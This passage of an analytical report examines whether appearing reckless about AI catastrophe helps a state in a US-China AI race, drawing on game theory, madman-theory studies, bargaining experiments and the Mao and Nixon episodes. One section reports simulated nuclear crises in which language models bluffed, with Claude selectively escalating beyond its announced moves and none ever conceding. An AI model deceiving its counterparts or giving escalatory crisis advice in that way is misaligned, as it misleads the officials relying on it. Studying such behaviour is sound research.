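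Dismissive talk doesn't help A in any of the four worlds, because none of them is Chicken. For the tactic to work, B has to be a state that would race against a pausing rival but pause against a racing one. No such state is possible under the formulas if a catastrophe does any harm. Between equals, a state that pauses alongside a pausing rival cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 12% to zero. If it pauses while its rival races, the risk falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the racer will probably win. In exchange for that small reduction, its own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

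Roussel and colleagues treat the severity of a disaster as an objective fact that is the same for both states. They leave differing beliefs about it to future work, though they expect such beliefs to matter. So the last column of the table goes beyond their model. It also assumes that B's view of the danger stays fixed. If A persuaded B that a catastrophe would be less severe, B could move from Safe Harmony to Trust, or from Trust to Preemption.

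### The case for a trust game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a rational state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race to superintelligence. They start from a premise held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it. They add that losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and that whoever did control it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens.

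They illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from restraint while the other side races. If B moves first, it restrains itself unless it is more than 90% sure that A is reckless. The more B fears a race, the more dismissive talk from A it will tolerate before choosing to race. Such talk does the most harm when B sees little difference between restraint and racing.

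Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a frightened state could end up racing. In it, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance that it will lose control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, but it would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, and American boasting would raise their estimate of the chance that it will build one.

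The argument applies only to rational, well-informed states, so it does not cover a leader who sincerely thinks the danger is a hoax. It also assumes that the dangers of winning are large. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and avoid a war over it might well prefer winning to mutual restraint.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They say AI is unlike the cliff-edge contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, which is a game of Chicken. A race, they say, is over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models are nearly the reverse. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but anyone can run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek without using them up. Babic and Wong therefore compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch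 a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone.

The stag hunt model fits trade in AI better than a contest over superintelligence, because two countries can share a chatbot but can't both have military dominance over each other. Babic and Wong's "stag", the reward for cooperating, consists partly of commercial gains and partly of avoiding dangerous mistakes. A government could want both and still prefer to have the most powerful system to itself.

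Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), respond to the objection that a state has to race because its opponent will. They argue that no state is certain to race, and that a state that holds back makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. They think racing is worthwhile only if the other side races too, though they say they are unsure of this. In mid-2025 they saw no real race yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They worried that a state acting as if there were a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, made the same point about China in 2026.

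The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. An American official who thinks the game is Chicken may try to look fearless in front of a Chinese official who thinks it is a trust game. The Chinese official's view then determines the effect, because the Chinese official decides how to respond.

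### Whether one side's restraint lowers the risk

Tan's result assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately and the danger is just as great. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the rival waits too and nobody deploys. With *I* at 1, π at one half and *D* at 100, a state holds out until *V* reaches 12 instead of 2. Even a small chance that the rival will wait therefore makes this threshold depend on the size of the disaster. If the rival then announces that nothing will stop it from deploying, and the state believes this, the threshold drops back to 2.

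In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a model in which restraint can lower the risk directly. Two AI developers choose how fast to go at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research. The leader can therefore make both sides safer by slowing down, but a follower that slows down does not change the risk while it remains behind. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-seeking companies in mind, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

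If the danger is low enough and each developer responds to the current state of the race, the only stable pattern is for both to go at full speed. If the danger is high, constant racing is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At levels of danger in between, both racing and restraint can be stable, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

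One of their examples from this middle range has the payoffs of a trust game. A developer with a small lead gets 0.345 if it races. If it slows down until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and about 0.370, by their formulas, if the rival slows down too. The leader would like to slow down, but it would race if the rival seemed determined to keep racing.

The high-danger case comes closest to Chicken, since the leader slows down while its rival doesn't. But the follower benefits, which is awkward for an American government that hopes to frighten China into restraint. As long as the United States is ahead, it has the most power to lower the risk, and a Chinese slowdown would not directly make anyone safer.

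A Chinese slowdown might still help indirectly. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If China slowed down, American developers could take more time over safety, and restraint would then make China somewhat safer, as it does in Chicken. But Chinese officials would have to believe that the Americans would take that time, and an American president who says there is no danger gives them little reason to believe it.

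### When neither side knows how dangerous AI is

The drivers in Chicken both know what a crash would do and differ only in how much they mind it, whereas much of the disagreement about AI is over facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether people could control a superintelligent system. If the danger is real for one superpower, it is probably real for the other. B may therefore treat A's dismissal as evidence that the danger is small, especially if A has the leading developers and might know something B doesn't.

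In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe made a mutual race worth 0, so B might give way to a reckless rival. If A's confidence persuades B that the chance is only one in fifty, the race is worth 2, the same as giving way. B then has no reason to give way, however reckless A seems.

The same speech can therefore make A look more likely to race and make the race look less frightening. In Chicken, A would do better to say that AI is terribly dangerous but that it will race anyway, because losing would be worse. This raises both B's fear and B's expectation that A will race.

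### Whether a rival can see restraint

A bluffer in Chicken needs to see the other car turn. If an ordinary A can't tell whether B has held back, racing gets it 4 if B has and 0 if B hasn't, while holding back gets it 3 if B has and 2 if B hasn't. A should therefore race only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B has held back. Without good intelligence, A could bluff successfully and still not dare to race.

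Seeing restraint matters for a different reason in a trust game, where each side wants proof of it before committing itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar, and so mixed together, that inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but are more hopeful about verifying restraint on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which would make it easier to tell apart from ordinary commercial work. They add that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

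Fudenberg and Koh consider developers that can hide new systems for some time before deploying them. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a developer that cheats can build before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint can last if the delay is short but may break down if it is too long. If the danger is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay is.

More information may also make restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium would be more stable if states were unsure who was ahead. Tan expects good monitoring to calm both sides while neither is close to deploying, since each can see that it has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, a state that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

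## Experiments and statistical studies of leaders who seem reckless

The argument for seeming unafraid depends on a guess about how opponents will react. Researchers have tested that guess using records of real disputes, surveys, laboratory games and, in 2026, simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the leaders. In the records, leaders whom foreigners consider mad mostly do badly. The experiments support the tactic a little more.

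Nearly all of these tests concern a threat with a demand attached, such as "leave this territory or we attack". A president who calls AI risk a hoax is making a claim about the world, and he may not be asking China for anything. By contrast, when Trump wanted trade concessions from South Korea in 2017, he reportedly told his trade representative to warn the Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute", according to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*. The Koreans could tell what he wanted and what he might do if he didn't get it, but a Chinese official can't learn either of those things from hearing AI risk called a hoax.

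### Leaders with a reputation for madness

The main statistical test is in McManus (2020), *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which corrects an article that appeared online the year before. McManus measured leaders' reputations for madness by looking for words like "crazy" in news coverage of them, and classified the reputations as strong, slight or none. Strong reputations make up only about half a percent of the main dataset.

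McManus first asked whether other countries are more likely to start military disputes with such leaders. The data cover 62,384 cases, each of them one country's behaviour towards another in a single year. The first country started a dispute, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force, in about 0.7% of cases. It was much more likely to do so if the other country's leader had a strong reputation for madness.

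McManus then checked whether the target in each of 759 disputes hit back with a military threat or action of its own. If it didn't, the side that started the dispute had arguably got its way. Targets hit back in 42% of the disputes. The madman theory predicts that they will do so less often when the leader who started the dispute seems mad, but McManus found that they did so more often when that leader had a strong reputation for madness.

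The table converts McManus's estimates into probabilities for a leader who would otherwise face a 1% chance of a challenge and a 42% chance of resistance.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance that a given country starts a dispute with the leader in a year | Chance that the target hits back when the leader starts a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.6% | 35% |
| Strong | 8% | 59% |

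The 35% is not statistically distinguishable from 42%.

Cause and effect could run the other way in the first column of results, since journalists may call a leader crazy because he keeps getting into disputes. McManus addressed this by using the previous year's reputation and controlling for each leader's recent disputes. The result also held when McManus left out American news sources, compared only similar cases, or averaged reputations over ten years. However, it depends partly on a few leaders, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 cases that influence it most.

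The finding about hitting back is much shakier. Only about 15 of the disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness. The effect disappears if reputation is averaged over five years instead of one. It also disappears among the 491 disputes in which the leader who started the dispute wanted to change the status quo, which are the ones most like a demand that a rival slow down. An early version of the study, which McManus (2017) summarised for a London School of Economics blog, found instead that perceived madness made targets less likely to hit back. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that a strong reputation for madness makes opponents yield, and that the evidence that it makes them resist is weak.

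In the same data, mad leaders who are the target of a dispute hit back less often than other leaders, in roughly 22% of disputes by the same arithmetic. This is odd, because a challenger would expect a madman to be more likely to hit back. Perhaps challengers wait until such a leader is too weak to respond.

The theory does get some support when the country that starts a dispute is militarily weak. If that country holds less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities, a leader with a slight reputation for madness makes the target less likely to retaliate. This finding is of little use to the United States, which is the stronger side in most of its disputes and has the leading AI companies.

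How far these findings apply to AI depends on what foreign officials infer from a dismissive speech. If Chinese officials see it as one more sign that Trump is generally erratic, McManus's data are relevant and suggest that Washington should expect more challenges. China might, for instance, speed up its own AI programme, as it would in a trust game. But if the officials think he is a normal politician who is optimistic about a new technology, they are not reacting to a reputation for madness. The data also contain few real games of Chicken, because most military disputes fall far short of a disaster that would ruin both sides.

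These studies also cover only reputations that leaders already had, and a leader who wants to seem reckless may not be able to. McManus cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

### Believable threats and doubtful promises

McManus thinks that leaders with a reputation for madness do badly because nobody trusts them to stop, so they can't give the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. In a talk with the same title as the earlier article, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2025) says this problem is worst when the reputation is very strong.

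This reasoning explains why McManus expects extreme preferences to help a leader if they concern a single issue, as Hitler's seemed to in 1938, and to hurt him if they extend to everything. On 3 September of that year Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on a man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. He and his colleagues evidently expected Hitler to weigh the consequences of his actions, but to want the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, far more than a normal leader would. They could also hope that he would be satisfied once he had it. A leader who wants everything will follow each concession with another demand, and a state that expects to fight him eventually may prefer to do so before he grows stronger.

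On its face, professed indifference to an AI catastrophe is also an extreme view about a single issue, which is the helpful kind.

AI differs from the Sudetenland, as Chamberlain saw it, because a state that falls behind in AI may become weaker in every later dispute, over Taiwan or trade or anything else. In a formal model by Andrew Kydd and McManus, a state can attack even after its demand has been met. The less a state minds war, the harder it can be for it to win concessions peacefully, because the other side fears giving up anything that would weaken it. A Chinese leader who thought the Americans were fearless would have the same reason not to slow AI development.

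*Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis, 2020), a dissertation, is more critical of the madman theory, arguing that leaders who seem irrational attract threats and force and do worse in negotiations. Its evidence comes from survey experiments, including one about the US-North Korea nuclear crisis, and from the Korean War, when American officials saw communist China as irrational and the Soviet Union as reasonable and dealt with them very differently.

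Campbell-Seremetis also objects that McManus's statistics rely on the media, which may not share decision-makers' views. Anyone studying China's reaction to American talk about AI will face the same problem, because even a hundred Chinese editorials about American recklessness would be weak evidence of what Xi Jinping expects the Americans to do.

### Surveys on imaginary crises

A survey experiment avoids the problem of cause and effect because the researcher gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, so any consistent difference in their answers must come from the story. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five such experiments and found that seeming mad brings a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries. Schwartz still regards this as clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found.

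Schwartz also found that seeming crazy significantly hurts a leader at home, which could cancel the advantage. Voters dislike such a leader because they want a competent one. Foreign governments can see this and may doubt that he will have enough support to carry out his threats. Responsible Statecraft applied this argument to Trump's tariffs in 2025. After businesses and the public reacted badly, he paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before striking any deals. The United States later agreed to temporarily cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30%, without yet receiving any specific, substantive concession.

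A frightened public could also restrain a president in an AI race, and most Americans already think the technology is moving too fast. But tariffs raise prices within months, whereas the main harm from reckless AI development might not appear until it was too late for voters to act. Public opinion may therefore restrain a president less on AI than on trade, which would make his recklessness more believable.

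A president who dismisses AI risk may also not seem mad at all. Someone who says he would accept a nuclear war sounds unhinged, but many sane people, including many researchers, say that AI won't kill everyone. The president would therefore probably avoid much of the loss of domestic support that Schwartz found, but he may miss out on the bargaining advantage of seeming mad.

Survey respondents lose nothing by giving up an imaginary territory, so a government whose own AI companies stood to lose billions might be much more stubborn than they are.

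Real commitments may work better than acting reckless. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), which also used survey experiments, found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave humans less control. Automating a threat is close to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, whereas a leader who gives a speech about AI keeps the same control as before.

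Recent commentary on Trump is mostly sceptical. In *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, Talmadge and Seitz (2025) argue that his madman tactics are unlikely to succeed in future. In the MIT CIS interview *Do madman tactics work?*, Seitz blames problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance. McManus also raises the problem of reassurance.

### Laboratory games of threat and ignorance

In a classic 1960 experiment that closely resembles the game of Chicken, *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining*, Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of telephone-company employees run two imaginary trucking firms, Acme and Bolt. The firms' quickest routes used the same one-lane stretch of road in opposite directions. If the trucks met there, one had to back up, and every second of delay cost money. Each player could also take a longer route, which lost money but avoided meeting the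 other truck.

Some pairs played without gates. In a second group, only Acme had a gate, which could block Bolt's way, and in a third, both firms had gates. Over 20 trips, the pairs without gates made a joint profit of about $2, those with one gate lost about $4, and those with two lost almost $9. The money was imaginary, but the players seem to have taken it seriously.

When only Acme had a gate, it lost $1.19 on average, while Bolt lost $2.87. In the pairs where neither firm could threaten the other, Acme made a profit of $1.22. Having the only gate therefore put Acme ahead of Bolt but left it worse off than if neither firm had been able to make threats. A government that cares mainly about beating its rival might accept that outcome, but one that cares about its own safety shouldn't. A gate can do real harm, though, so the result is more relevant to threats such as cutting off a rival's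 supply of chips than to pretending not to be afraid.

Announcing a choice can help a player get the outcome they prefer if only one side can make an announcement. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Russell Cooper and colleagues used a game in which two players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing unless their choices match. Without messages, their choices matched about half the time. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, they matched 95% of the time, usually on the outcome that player preferred. When both could make announcements at once, they matched 55% of the time.

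A boastful government should gain less from its announcements in Chicken than in Cooper's game. In Cooper's game, a player who means to give way has good reason to say so, since otherwise both may end up with nothing. In Chicken, A wants B to give way whatever A intends to do, so B should trust A's announcement less. China can also make announcements, and if both governments declare that nothing will slow them down, the experiment with two speakers is the closer match.

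Bargainers can also gain from not knowing how their offers affect the other side. Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch tested this in *Strategic Ignorance in Ultimatum Bargaining* (2013), where a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. The proposer chose between two offers, one of which always earned the proposer more. That offer was sometimes good for the responder and sometimes bad. Responders often refused a bad offer when the proposer knew it was bad, but accepted nearly every offer when the proposer couldn't know.

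The players in this experiment gave way because they didn't blame someone who couldn't have known better, not because they were frightened. A government that claims to see no danger in AI may not get the same leniency. Governments have had years of warnings about AI from their own researchers, so a rival would be more likely to regard their ignorance as a choice.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled experiments with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions would affect others. Having the option to stay ignorant cut generous behaviour by about 16 percentage points. The harm in these experiments fell on somebody else, so participants lost little by not knowing. Ignorance would make less sense if the catastrophe could kill the person choosing it. But an official who expects a safety report to force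 him into an unpopular decision has a similar reason not to order one, even if he isn't thinking about bargaining with China.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

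On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action, possibly falsely, and chose its actual one without seeing the opponent's choice. The choices ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

The models differed widely in how often they treated unpredictability as a strategy, and the one that did so most often did not perform well.

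| Model | Turns on which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | Share of opponents' ratings that called its recent signals "not credible" | Wins in 12 games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 8% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 21% | 4 |

Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, and wrote that it knew when it was "performing for the cameras". Its actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with nearly three quarters of the time for the other two models. But Payne had told the models that one of the two fictional leaders was unpredictable, so some of this reasoning came from his briefing.

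Claude did better by deceiving more selectively. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the fighting became more serious, it usually went further than it had said, and its opponents never adjusted.

Opponents rarely backed down when faced with nuclear threats. They de-escalated 25% of the time after 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from alerts to strikes, and 18% of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The few threats that worked came from players who had already shown that they would act. Payne doesn't give a comparable figure for how opponents responded to milder moves, so it is hard to tell whether the threats themselves had any effect.

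Looking timid also led to losses. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Its opponents treated this restraint as real and pushed harder. When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games, partly because its opponents still predicted that it would hold back. In a real game of Chicken, opponents could likewise push harder against an openly fearful government. That is a reason not to advertise fear, but it doesn't show that advertising fearlessness would have done any better.

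The games are weak evidence about governments. No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although the menu included eight ways of doing so. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting line. Because the models never backed down for any opponent, the games are a poor test of whether recklessness makes opponents back down. The models were also trained on Schelling and Kahn, or at least on a great deal of writing about them, so a model that praises the "rationality of irrationality" may just be repeating the theory. Payne cites an earlier comparison, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models in that comparison also failed to distinguish properly between different kinds of opponent, which the madman theory requires a rival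 to do.

The games do show how such models reason about crises, which will matter more if officials ask them for advice. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring the use of AI in crisis decisions. A model that treats every concession as a humiliation would give officials poor advice on how to interpret an American speech about AI, whatever the speaker meant.

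## Mao on nuclear war, Nixon's 1969 alert and the denial of climate change

Players in a laboratory game of Chicken risk a few dollars, whereas Mao Zedong and Richard Nixon were dealing with nuclear war. Both appeared, at least for a while, to fear it less than other people did. Some American presidents similarly played down climate change, a slower danger. None of these leaders won a clear concession from a rival by doing so, though the reasons differ.

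### What Mao said in Moscow

Mao, the leader of communist China, is the closest precedent for a government that dismisses catastrophic AI risk. In November 1957 he spoke in Moscow to delegates from more than sixty communist and workers' parties. According to *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), he began with an estimate that a nuclear war would kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, which he thought was too low. But even if half of them died, he said, the other half would remain, imperialism would be destroyed and the whole world would be socialist. He expected the population to recover within fifty or a hundred years. People often remember him boasting that China could survive such a war, but he didn't say how many of the survivors would be Chinese.

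Mao acknowledged that the danger was real. He called the prospect "very scary", insisted that China would fight only if the imperialists forced it to, and said he wanted fifteen years of peace. In Ellsberg's terms, Mao was claiming to have unusual values: he accepted that nuclear war would be terrible but seemed to mind it less than other leaders did. In a game of Chicken, this works better than calling the danger a hoax, because it leaves the other driver as frightened as before.

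Mao also thought bold words worked. In the same speech he credited a single Soviet telegram with stopping the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956, and asked whether steel or a word was stronger. He did not mention the heavy financial pressure that the United States had put on Britain.

### Bluff, morale or belief

China had no atomic bomb in 1957, so Mao could only try to persuade the Americans that their bombs did not scare him. Schelling described this defensive use of disbelief, in which a person seems too stubborn to be worth threatening.

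Mao was partly addressing his own side. In Moscow he complained that members of the communist camp still believed America was strong. According to Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, he called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946 to stop Western nuclear threats from intimidating the party's rank and file. He also held that people, not weapons, would decide a future war. Soon after the remark, the head of the party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who specialised in rockets and nuclear energy.

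Mao acted as if he thought the bomb was important. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that he authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. In June 1958 he told his military commission that China would make some bombs because people said a country without them counted for nothing. In 1969, after clashes on the Soviet border, he led the drafting of a directive telling the army to prepare for nuclear war. According to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026), Chinese leaders of his era generally played down nuclear weapons in public while preparing extensively for their use.

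The best evidence that Mao meant what he said comes from private conversations. Austin Jersild's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, published by the Wilson Center, quotes Mao telling the Soviet ambassador in May 1956 that even a significant loss of population did not necessarily destroy a nation. Early in 1955, China's ambassador in Moscow had told a Soviet official that Mao believed China could lose 100 million people or more to an American nuclear attack and still carry on the struggle. If Mao only wanted to bluff Washington, he had no need to tell Soviet officials this in private, although he may have wanted to impress them with China's value as an ally.

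Mao may well have believed that a country of more than 600 million people could outlast a nuclear war, and he also found it useful to say so. But his wish for fifteen years of peace suggests that he was much more careful than he sounded.

### The end of Soviet nuclear aid

On 15 October 1957, a month before Mao's speech, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. It broke that promise in June 1959. The speech shocked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the East Europeans, but Shen and Xia conclude that it did not affect nuclear aid. In the months that followed, the Soviets sent China missiles and about a hundred specialists to teach soldiers how to use them. In April 1958 Khrushchev assured the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the bomb model would come quickly.

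The documented causes of the break begin that summer. China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and the Soviet Union shared the blame for the confrontation with the United States. During the crisis China obtained an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. The Soviets asked for it, waited months, and then found that a crucial part of its heat-seeking system was missing, which infuriated Khrushchev. His government was also negotiating a nuclear test ban with Washington and London. In a letter to Beijing of 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership gave these talks as its reason for not sending China a sample bomb, arguing that they might collapse if Western governments learned of the transfer. By then the sample bomb had apparently been in guarded railway cars for about half a year, while Soviet officials found fault with the storeroom that the Chinese had built for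 it.

The speech may still have contributed indirectly. The shelling made Khrushchev fear that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly, and he might well have interpreted it in light of the Moscow speech, which he had heard, but this is conjecture. The Wilson Center history records that Soviet officials compiled a dossier of alarming Chinese remarks about nuclear war in 1960, after the Soviet advisers had left China. Given that timing, the dossier seems more likely to have been compiled for use in the quarrel than to have caused it.

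The shelling also brought Mao a short-term gain. Khrushchev resented it, but during the crisis his government issued two public statements extending Soviet nuclear protection to China. It later withheld the model atomic bomb. An ally that can't let its partner be defeated may have to support it, then look for ways to avoid being put in that position again.

The loss slowed China's programme but did not stop it. The Chinese named their bomb project "596", after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the Soviet decision a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese and left Moscow with no leverage over them.

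### American plans to strike China's nuclear sites

A reputation for not fearing nuclear war can also invite an attack, since a rival may want to stop such a leader from getting nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities.

Burr and Richelson show that the discussion was serious. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to force China into a test ban treaty, from propaganda campaigns to a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman thought it unrealistic to use open military force, especially without Soviet approval. In June, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting in his diary and mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows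 that the State Department cut this passage when it published the entry. In September President Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a distant site would be shot down.

The officials' recorded worries were mostly about the consequences of China having a bomb. They expected other countries to build bombs too, and they feared that Asian governments would move closer to Beijing and that the United States would lose its position in the region. These fears would have applied to any hostile Chinese government. But officials also thought that Soviet leaders were more responsible than Chinese ones about the danger of nuclear escalation, and in October 1963 Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to the president, published an article on the "madness of Mao Tse-tung". Mao's talk probably helped to create that impression,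 but it is, again, conjecture that his 1957 speech led directly to the strike plans of 1963.

Khrushchev, who had heard Mao in person, gave the Americans a different interpretation. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman tried to interest him in restraining China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev replied that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, and that whoever lacked them "was the one who shouted the loudest". He had political reasons to say this, since he could hardly plot with Washington against another communist state, but his description fits Mao fairly well.

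The State Department planner Robert Johnson reached a similar view after studying the problem at length. He considered China's military policy essentially prudent and thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. In April 1964 he added that an American strike might miss some sites, could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases, and would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. One White House aide concluded from Johnson's earlier work that there was less reason to attack China if it was basically cautious.

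The United States did not attack, partly because the Soviets would not join in and partly because President Lyndon Johnson faced an election. Robert Johnson's argument fits poorly with the madman theory, since it implies that, so far as Mao's image mattered, China was safer because American specialists did not take it at face value.

### Nixon's secret alert

Richard Nixon had faith in nuclear threats because, as vice president, he had come to believe that President Eisenhower ended the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons. A State Department official who checked the story in 1965 found no documents recording such a specific threat, according to Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*. The secretary of state had told India's prime minister that America would probably fight harder if the armistice talks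 failed, and assumed that he would pass this on to China. Burr and Kimball doubt that such warnings mattered much to Mao.

In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to accept his terms for ending the Vietnam War, and he thought the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, could force it to. In March his adviser Henry Kissinger sent him a memorandum that suggested making Moscow fear that the Americans were running out of patience and "may get out of control". That spring the US Navy practised laying mines in the Philippines, hoping that Hanoi would notice and expect a blockade, but Hanoi did not change its position. In July Nixon sent word through a French intermediary that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if there was no progress by 1 November. His staff drew up plans for a heavy bombing and mining campaign, and one draft included nuclear strikes on mountain passes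 and railway lines.

Nixon called off the campaign in October, partly because of huge antiwar protests planned for that month and the next, and put American nuclear forces on alert instead. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes nearly three weeks in which American bombers stood at higher readiness, more missile submarines went to sea, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. In the last days of October, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons circled over eastern Alaska. The administration hid the alert from the public and its allies, and did not tell the commanders what it was for.

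Nixon's 1969 alert is the clearest case of feigned recklessness among the three, because the people involved wrote down what they were doing. Nixon's chief of staff noted in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "signal-type activity going around the world" to jar the Soviets and North Vietnamese. In 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The public did not learn of the alert until the 1980s, and the government did not release the main Pentagon file until 2002.

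### Why Moscow did not respond

American commanders reported that the Soviet navy had seen their ships in the Gulf of Aden. But on 20 October a briefing for Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, still included the question of whether the Soviets or North Vietnamese were detecting the operation at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his meeting that day. American analysts struggled to tell which Soviet moves were reactions to the alert, since a scheduled American nuclear exercise and crises in Lebanon and Somalia could also explain them. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute Soviet concern, and no reflection of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Burr and Kimball had found no evidence in Soviet memoirs that the leadership even knew about it. The Soviets may have noticed more than these sources show, because American censors had blacked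 out most of the intelligence reports on their reactions.

There was no concession, though Kissinger briefly expected one. When the Soviet ambassador asked to see Nixon in mid-October, Kissinger took the request as a sign of a "big break" on Vietnam.

One weakness of the alert was its caution. The White House wanted actions that the Soviets would notice but not find alarming, and the Pentagon ruled out extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because they risked an incident. These precautions were sensible, but they defeated the alert's purpose of making Nixon seem reckless, since a leader who feared nuclear war could have ordered the same measures.

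The Soviets would also have had to guess what the bombers had to do with Vietnam, because the alert came with no demand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, writing afterwards that it was hard to measure the operation's success because its objectives were unknown. If Wheeler could not tell what the alert was for, a Soviet officer watching ships in the Gulf of Aden had little chance of working it out. State Department historians with full access to the classified files found no definitive explanation either. They suggested that the alert was meant either to add pressure over Vietnam or to deter the Soviet Union from a nuclear strike on China during the two countries' border conflict. The Vietnam theory has better support, since Kissinger wanted forces to look ready for anything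 "on or about 1 November 1969", the date of the ultimatum to Hanoi.

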